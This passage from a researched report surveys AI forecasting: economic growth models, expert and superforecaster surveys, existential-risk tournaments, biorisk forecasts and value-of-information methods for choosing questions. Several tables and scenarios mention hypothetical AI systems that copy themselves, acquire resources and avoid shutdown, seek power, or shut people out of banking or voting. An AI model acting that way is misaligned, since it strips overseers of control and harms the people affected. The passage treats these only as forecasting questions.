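4. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption and new investment, aiming for the greatest benefit to households over time. More output pays for more chips, and the loop begins again.

In an ordinary economy, companies can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine eventually adds less to output. In GATE, companies can also add labour by building more chips to run AI. Once AI can do every task, doubling the chips and machines nearly doubles output, which helps to pay for the next doubling.

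Until then, the tasks that only people can do hold the economy back. GATE combines tasks with a CES function like the one used for research labour and chips, and its default value of ρ is −0.65. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks, and everyone moves to the remaining ones. The economy's total labour input can then rise to at most this multiple of its starting level:

(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

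If people can't switch tasks, the exponent is 1/ρ and the gains are smaller:

| Tasks automated | People switch tasks | People can't switch |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | about 345 times | about 35 times |

The multiples show how far labour input can rise, but the growth rate depends on how quickly it rises. A 2.5-fold increase amounts to growth of about 20% a year over five years, but only 3% a year over thirty. This explains much of the gap between GATE's projections and those of the surveyed economists, who mostly expect adoption to take decades. Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE's default run, growth can exceed 20% a year with just 30% of tasks automated, and passes 30% a year somewhere between 50% and 70% automation.

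The default run also gives some unrealistic results. World output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. They therefore added three obstacles at once: AI companies that can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who can't switch tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation.

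Epoch AI presents GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. Potlogea and Ho take the $25 trillion as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't tell why actual investment is so much lower. They allow that one reason may be that investors see obstacles the model leaves out.

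### What economists dispute in GATE

The model's most obvious omission is physical equipment. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, acknowledges that it treats software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although software can't repair a pipe without a robot. The model also assumes that enough computing power can eventually automate anything, and that businesses need no time to learn to use a new technology. Because a single planner makes every decision, it also leaves out monopolies.

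In a review for Epoch, the economist Ben Golub praises how GATE represents chips and software but questions its fixed value of ρ. AI that helps an experienced professional today might supervise or replace that person later, so the degree to which people and AI depend on each other should change over time. The model also leaves out new tasks that automation might create. Golub thinks many of the main predictions could be fragile if ρ changed or varied widely across the economy. Such fragility would matter more than an error in one parameter because Epoch asks readers to trust the model's general patterns above all.

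A reader commenting on *On Not Feeling the AGI* raises a related objection, that GATE's design excludes the strongest argument growth economists make, the *Baumol effect*. When some goods become very cheap to produce, people spend a growing share of their income on things that are still expensive, such as care from another person. Overall growth then depends increasingly on the slowest sectors. In GATE, slow progress on some tasks does limit the gains from progress on others, but there is only one final product, so consumers can't shift their spending in this way.

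Other critics think GATE is too cautious. It leaves out technological progress outside AI and can't represent a software intelligence explosion without producing absurd economic growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. That is reasonable, but the model's omissions may not cancel out, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that it is about right.

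### Work hours, electricity and AI companions

The institute's LEAP panel asks about changes that people would notice sooner. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median member of the public expected 10%. AI may save only a small part of each hour it assists with, so productivity could rise only slightly even if the experts are right.

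The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1%, and 15% of adults to be using AI every day by then for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship, up from 6% at the time of the survey. The median forecast for 2040 was 30%. The category is broad enough to include talking to a chatbot about a bad day at work.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave much lower answers to similar questions. Their medians for 2030 were 10% of work hours and 4% of electricity. Their medians for the rapid scenario, 24% and 7.4%, were closer to what LEAP's experts expected overall. The gap is probably not mainly due to profession, since LEAP's own economists did not differ consistently from its other experts. These forecasts nearly double from one panel to the other, so they warrant a wide margin of error.

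In summer 2026 LEAP asked about AI's possible benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of the deaths.

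The median expert expected that, if AI advanced rapidly, rich economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate. Developing economies would grow by about 6%, roughly as fast as in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty. Forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay close to its present 5.4 out of 10 however fast AI advances.

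### How important will AI be by 2040?

LEAP has also twice asked its panelists how important AI will be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is the technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist gives a probability for each level, and the probability-weighted average is that person's expected level.

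The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from summer 2025 with those from spring 2026, using only people who answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages changed much less than individual answers did. About 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. Still, the share of experts who thought level 8 was most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The gap between experts and the public also grew, from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled to 0.64.

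In 2026 the average expert gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with forecasts of economic growth close to the recent trend. The experts may think AI will change politics or personal life more than it changes output. They may also make bolder forecasts when a question has no unit of measurement.

The public is also less hopeful about AI than experts and superforecasters are. 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts think AI will make people better at difficult decisions, while the public leans slightly towards the opposite view. About two-thirds of both experts and the public expect people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

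## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and why do forecasters disagree?

Some forecasters think AI could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked several groups how likely this is, and their answers have differed by more than a hundredfold.

AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, as an insurer does by counting crashes among similar drivers. They have tried substitutes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters are also usually asked about the risk by 2100, while superforecasters earned their records on questions that mostly settled within two years.

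Paying forecasters for accuracy creates a further problem, because nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Suppose a tournament fines forecasters the square of their error. If humanity survives, someone who said 10% pays 0.01 and someone who said zero pays nothing. If humanity dies out, nobody pays. Forecasters therefore minimise their fines by answering zero, whatever they believe.

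### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring to avoid both the long wait for an outcome and the problem that nobody could collect a payout after extinction. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. They can score those predictions as soon as both teams have answered, so forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about 2100.

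If the teams can't communicate, and both include people who are good at finding the right answer, then the right answer should be the best guide to what the other team will say. But two teams that both wrote 1% for everything would also predict each other perfectly, so the organisers need rules that make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical.

Reciprocal scoring has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on some real questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that this success carries over to extinction. Careful forecasters could find evidence about Covid-19 policies. Where there is little evidence, extra effort may not make forecasts more accurate, and forecasters may score better by guessing what others usually think. The institute has also published its earlier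 results, so future participants could score well by copying the old medians with small adjustments.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports 169 forecasters, a mix of superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them while working in teams. They could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

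These were the median forecasts for 2100. In the first two rows, the experts are specialists in AI:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The AI experts also disagreed widely with one another. The middle half of their extinction forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference, while the two groups' medians differed only eightfold.

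The superforecasters' extinction forecast may be low partly because they thought advanced AI was far off. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. They also said they would more than quadruple their extinction forecast if such AI did arrive by then. On those figures, raising the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 50% would slightly more than double the overall extinction risk, to about 0.9%. This rough calculation from group medians suggests that later AGI dates explain only part of the gap with the experts.

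Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no result would soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. A more innocent explanation for the first pattern is that they sincerely expected the danger to come later.

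The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. This would support the superforecasters' lower estimates if people who predict others well also make more accurate long-range forecasts, which the institute is still testing. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view could predict others' answers well whether or not that view was correct. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on shorter-term questions that have since resolved.

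Who took part probably affected the results too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. One reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

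The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. But nobody had tested that, and even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it could change a forecast by a factor of 1,000.

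### What would change their minds?

Some critics thought the superforecasters had not engaged with the best arguments for AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views to find out whether longer discussion would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to give more than 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to choose them. Because participants were selected for their opposing views, the two groups' medians do not represent superforecasters and experts in general.

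For eight weeks, participants argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

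The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

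Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question. From about 250 ideas, the institute chose the most promising and asked how likely each event was by 2030 and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. It then calculated what each person's forecast implied if the event did not happen. These are some of the group medians:

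| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
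| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technology that could cause extinction is expected | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Each group would learn a lot if people it trusts changed their minds. This is reasonable, because something important would presumably have persuaded them, but it doesn't identify what that evidence would be. METR's finding is more useful because it concerns the AI itself. Sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments, but a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise their median forecast tenfold. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without such a demonstration.

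The answer to the METR question would still be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. No single question could easily do much more, because a consistent forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise their forecast to 1%. Several surprises at once might bring the groups much closer together, but the institute did not ask how people would react to that.

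Some events that feature heavily in public debate would not have changed how likely the median member of either group thought extinction was. One was US economic growth averaging more than 4% from 2023 to 2030, though such a boom might change many people's views about AI's usefulness.

### Different dates and different starting points

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

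Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the dispute is about timing. They are partly right, but the longer question also covers outcomes far milder than extinction, and people could reach similar totals while worrying about different outcomes. No one has a record of forecasting over centuries, either.

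The groups also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard. Concerned participants pointed out that humans, as a more intelligent species, had driven many other large mammals to extinction. Sceptics thought humanity would die out only if many things went wrong, while concerned participants thought its survival depended on many things going right.

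This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. If catastrophe requires six independent failures, each with a 40% chance, the risk is about 0.4%. If survival requires six independent safeguards to all work, each with a 95% chance, the risk is about 26%. Neither set of numbers comes from the study, but both look moderate before they are multiplied. Arguing about a single step would do little to settle which description is right.

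Several of the sceptics considered the risk worryingly high despite their low forecasts. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

### A narrower question: AI and epidemics

The institute's later work on biological risk uses a less extreme event, a nearer date and conditions that researchers can test. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 skilled generalists about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments.

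Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts implied the risk had already risen fivefold. But the participants had assumed the test was hard for AI. Once they learned how soon a model passed it, they might reasonably have decided that the test was a weaker sign of real danger than they had thought.

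A laboratory trial soon provided more direct evidence. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks:

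| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions. After seeing the results, 65 forecasters again estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. The new median is not a direct update of the 2025 study's 0.3%, because the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

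The trial is limited evidence of safety. With 153 participants, success rates of 6.6% and 5.2% mean that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken. The forecasters said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

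The important difference from the XPT is that these forecasters had a result to respond to. Their views moved closer together after they saw the result of one experiment and each other's answers, whereas four months of argument about extinction in the XPT had almost no effect. Some of the convergence may be conformity, however, because the forecasters saw the result and the answers at the same time.

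### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they object to using probabilities of AI extinction to justify costly laws. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that forecasters of AI extinction have no good one to offer. There are no similar past events to count, and there is no reliable theory like the one that lets scientists estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. Forecasters therefore have only their own judgement, backed by a record of success on other questions.

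They use a thought experiment to show why such a record is not enough. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts, scored with the common logarithmic rule, to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. The number grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the second forecaster's minimum probability.

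This is a strong argument against treating 0.1% as more trustworthy than one in a million. It applies less to cruder exaggeration, because by the same formula several hundred forecasts could show that someone who never gave a probability below 20% was exaggerating. Still, a good record on elections or wars may reveal little about a person's judgement of AI.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a stronger argument for short-range forecasts than for forecasts of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasting AI milestones.

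A more effective reply came from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who pointed out that uncertainty is as much a reason not to assume the risk is low as not to assume it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. If nobody knows the risk, governments should also ask whether their policies would be adequate if it were high. Doing nothing is also a choice that depends on a view of the risk, even if that view is unstated. The XPT's numbers are too weak to justify either assuming that AI development is safe or halting it on the strength of those numbers alone.

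Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe already includes the forecaster's guess about what people will do to prevent it, a problem that better data would not solve. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because they saw governments starting to respond, so it would be a mistake to treat those lower estimates as a reason for governments to stop.

A government choosing a policy needs to compare the risk with and without it. The biological-risk study includes such a comparison. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of customers and orders for synthetic genetic material. These figures are still judgements, but they are about specific measures that a government could require.

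## How do these groups decide which questions to ask?

A careful forecast can take hours and a new dataset can take months, so forecasting organisations have to leave out most of the questions they could ask about the future of AI. Epoch AI chooses mainly by its staff's judgement and feedback from users. The AI Futures Project starts from a scenario and looks for signs that it is coming true. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how much people would learn from the answer to each question.

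### Epoch AI: judgement and feedback from users

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) lists the questions that its staff ask before they take on a project with a partner. Apart from whether the price is fair, there are four:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Will the project deepen understanding of AI? | Early studies of whether training data would run short |
| Will the partner make important decisions about AI? | Repeated work for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
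| Will the results be public? | Data on AI models for biology, which Epoch AI published after reporting privately to the funder Sentinel Bio |
| Can Epoch AI learn from the partner? | A study of AI's electricity demand with EPRI, an energy research nonprofit |

The current list, in Epoch AI's *Funders*, also asks whether Epoch AI will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

These tests are better at ruling projects out than at ranking the rest. Almost any study of AI deepens understanding a little, and Epoch AI gives no rule for what to do when the tests conflict. For example, governments make some of the most important decisions about AI but often need advice on sensitive subjects to stay private, so Epoch AI makes exceptions for such work. In 2025 it was more hesitant about testing companies' models before release. Its staff would have learned a lot, but confidentiality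 agreements might have stopped them from sharing it.

The main criterion for building a new benchmark is whether it would improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, to help show how well AI can solve problems that are new to it.

Epoch AI also surveys its users. In the 2025 survey, a policy specialist at the KIRA Center described using Epoch AI's database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with that of other countries, for a report that informed talks with senior German policymakers. Answers like this help Epoch AI decide which work to continue, but they are less useful for finding neglected questions, because respondents mostly use what it already produces.

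For 2026, Epoch AI planned to expand its data collection, build more benchmarks and study subjects including robotics, business use of AI and the automation of AI research. It wanted to prioritise data sources that were important, neglected and practical to collect, and to concentrate on the leading AI developers. By February, it had published a report on how well robots perform industrial, household and navigation tasks.

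Money also affects the choice. Epoch AI described three further studies, each of about three months, that it would start only if someone paid for them:

- whether the cost of running AI at a given level of ability will keep falling as fast as it has
- whether a shortage of training data will hold back progress
- who uses AI, in which countries and for what

All three seem at least as important as much of Epoch AI's existing work, so their absence from its publications would be weak evidence of its staff's priorities.

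These groups make all these choices in the belief that people will make better decisions, on average, if they know more about AI. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* doubted this, because three of Epoch AI's well-informed staff had recently made what the reader considered a terrible decision. The reader probably meant leaving to start Mechanize, a company that aims to help automate work. One disputed decision can't refute a claim about averages, but it suggests that people with the same data can act very differently when they want different things.

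### The AI Futures Project: working backwards from a scenario

AI Digest's yearly survey closely follows the developments that someone who takes the AI 2027 scenario seriously would watch for. In that scenario, companies automate AI research, their models then improve very quickly, and people gradually hand power to AI systems that may not share their aims. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview".

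The 2025 edition had eleven questions. Five were about scores on benchmarks for skills related to AI research, such as programming and using a computer. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models in areas such as cyberattacks and acting without human control. The other two were about AI companies' revenue and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

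For 2026, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest chose the developments that they thought "most important to track". Besides questions about revenues and coding uplift, the survey includes four that also appear as markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events:

- *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*
- *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, which covers the hardest level of that benchmark
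- *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*
- *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which compares the shares of Americans who think that the benefits or the drawbacks are greater

The rules for settling these questions reflect the scenario too. A benchmark result counts only if the AI costs no more to run than people would cost for the same work. On FrontierMath, an AI also can't submit many answers and keep whichever one an automatic checker accepts. A company that wanted to replace its researchers would care about both conditions, because it would need AI it could afford and answers it could use without already knowing the solution.

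Someone with a different view of AI would have chosen other questions. Epoch AI (2025) describes the possibility that AI will mainly affect society through gradual adoption, as organisations spend years or decades learning to use it. A survey based on that view might look like this:

| The 2026 survey asks about | A survey about gradual adoption might ask about |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The share of companies that have reorganised a department around AI |
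| The doubling time of time horizons | The time between a hospital buying an AI system and using it every day |
| The speed-up for software engineers | Output per hour in law, accounting and customer service |
| AI companies' revenues | Their customers' savings |

Someone worried mainly about present harms might instead ask about fraud or unfair hiring decisions, which appear in neither column.

A question can help settle which view is right only if people with different views expect different answers. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others. But a person can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far away, because benchmarks capture so little of what people do. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ crucially on this point. Suppose one of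 them gave a 70% chance of a record score and the other gave 60%. If the record were then set, an observer who had trusted both equally should favour the first by only 7 to 6.

Even a benchmark designed to track AI research may be a poor guide to the automation of that research. METR's RE-Bench gives an AI a few machine-learning problems with clear feedback and few tasks to handle at once. Researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and run many experiments at the same time. An excellent score is therefore compatible with both the scenario and much slower progress.

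Cotra asked a more direct question in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. If the leading AI company fired all its technical staff at the end of 2026, would its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%? Cotra put the chance of so small a slowdown at 10%. This question is much closer to what the scenario's readers want to know, but no company will run the experiment, so somebody would have to judge the answer.

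Forecasters often choose a second-best question because somebody already collects the data for it. Cotra, for example, disliked the standard question about whether people name technology as the most important issue. Cotra would have preferred to ask where people typically rank AI among all issues, but knew of no regular poll that asked this.

The AI Futures Project has faced the same trade-off in its own forecasts. In April 2026 it called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. By August its scenario had not changed, but Lifland and colleagues were giving more weight to coding uplift, even though it is harder to measure.

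### The Forecasting Research Institute: asking what would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to choose questions more systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started with human extinction caused by AI before 2100 and looked for the earlier events that would be most informative about whether it would happen. They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

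The project had five steps:

1. The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, then named events that would greatly change that estimate. The events usually had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. Interviewees placed them at successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.
2. Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top-rated question.
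3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. They estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened.
4. The same eight spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Eleven experts rated some of the shortlist too.
5. The superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold in the same way.

The second step took most of the work. One interviewee had imagined AI taking away many people's control over an important part of their lives, for instance by blacklisting them. The finished question resolves as "yes" if any one of several events happens. In one, AI systems stop at least 1% of a country's population from using their money for a year or more. In another, they prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

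A *conditional tree* is a diagram that links such events to the final outcome. Each branch shows how the risk changes if an event happens or doesn't. In one tree, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk started at 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if experts came to believe that a small group could make an extinction-level pathogen cheaply and AI killed over a million people without an effective response, and it fell by half if neither happened.

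### How to calculate the value of information

The *value of information* (VOI) combines the size of these changes with the probability of each one. Call the final outcome U and the earlier event C. McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a change in the risk from *p* to *q*, it is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

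*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the full calculation as computer code, which amounts to:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. They also think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and that the risk would be 15% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 20% of 15% plus 80% of 2.5% is 5%.

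| Outcome | Probability | New risk | Divergence from 5% | Probability × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 15% | 0.07025 | 0.01405 |
| It doesn't happen | 80% | 2.5% | 0.00800 | 0.00640 |
| Total (VOI) | | | | 0.02045 |

The total means little by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most that the forecaster could possibly learn. That maximum is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen:

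maximum VOI = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At a risk of 5%, the maximum is 0.19852, so the question has 10.3% of the maximum value. This means the forecaster expects the answer to remove about a tenth of their uncertainty about the catastrophe. Dividing by the maximum also allows comparison between forecasters who start at 0.1% and those who start at 20%.

A dramatic event can make a poor question if it is very unlikely, because the answer will almost certainly be "no", and that answer would barely change the forecast. If the event in this example had only a 1% chance but would still raise the risk to 15%, the question would have about 0.4% of the maximum value.

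### Were the new questions better?

Of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated, they found nine more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions that would settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. Among questions that would settle later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

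These are some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum value:

| Event | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% | – |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of banking, voting or other basic activities | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
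| By 2030, experts think an extinction-level pathogen will be feasible and cheap | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, there is still no AI that is both generally capable and aligned | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2040, AI matches human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Governments restrict computing power | Platform | 0.13% | – |

The figure of nine depends heavily on a few people. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of basic activities by 2030, but would have raised the extinction risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, if it did. This event therefore accounted for half of that person's total risk, which gave the question a score of 25%. The other seven mostly thought the event more likely, but would have changed their risk estimates far less if it happened. Without that one answer, the average for the interview questions that settle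 by 2030 would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%, which is still several times the platform questions' average of roughly 0.1%.

The comparison was also biased towards the interview questions, because the team had shortlisted many of them after these same superforecasters, or staff standing in for the experts, rated them highly. It had chosen the platform questions mainly for their popularity. As a check, the team included two interview questions picked at random from those with low early ratings, and they scored 0.02% and 0.26%. Two platform questions scored slightly higher, at 0.27% and 0.28%. The result therefore supports interviewing people and then discarding the weaker questions, but it does not show that a typical question from an expert is better than a popular one.

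Users of forecasting platforms are not usually trying to learn about extinction. Some popular questions were about AI playing chess, making films or competing in robot football, and they scored close to zero. A list of possible 2026 events written by Manifold users includes the size of the largest training run, but also whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI, will publish another book. People enjoy forecasting such things, which is reason enough for a platform to ask about them.

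The interviews also produced a different mix of topics:

| Topic | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment (whether AI does what people intend) | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

Some questions belong to several topics, so these are shares of all the topic labels. Part of the difference comes from who took part. The team found experts through its funders and its own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, which helps explain why the experts suggested questions about misalignment and disaster. But the platforms also had few questions on these topics. When McCaslin compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with the platforms' questions, only two had a close match.

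### The limits of measuring informativeness

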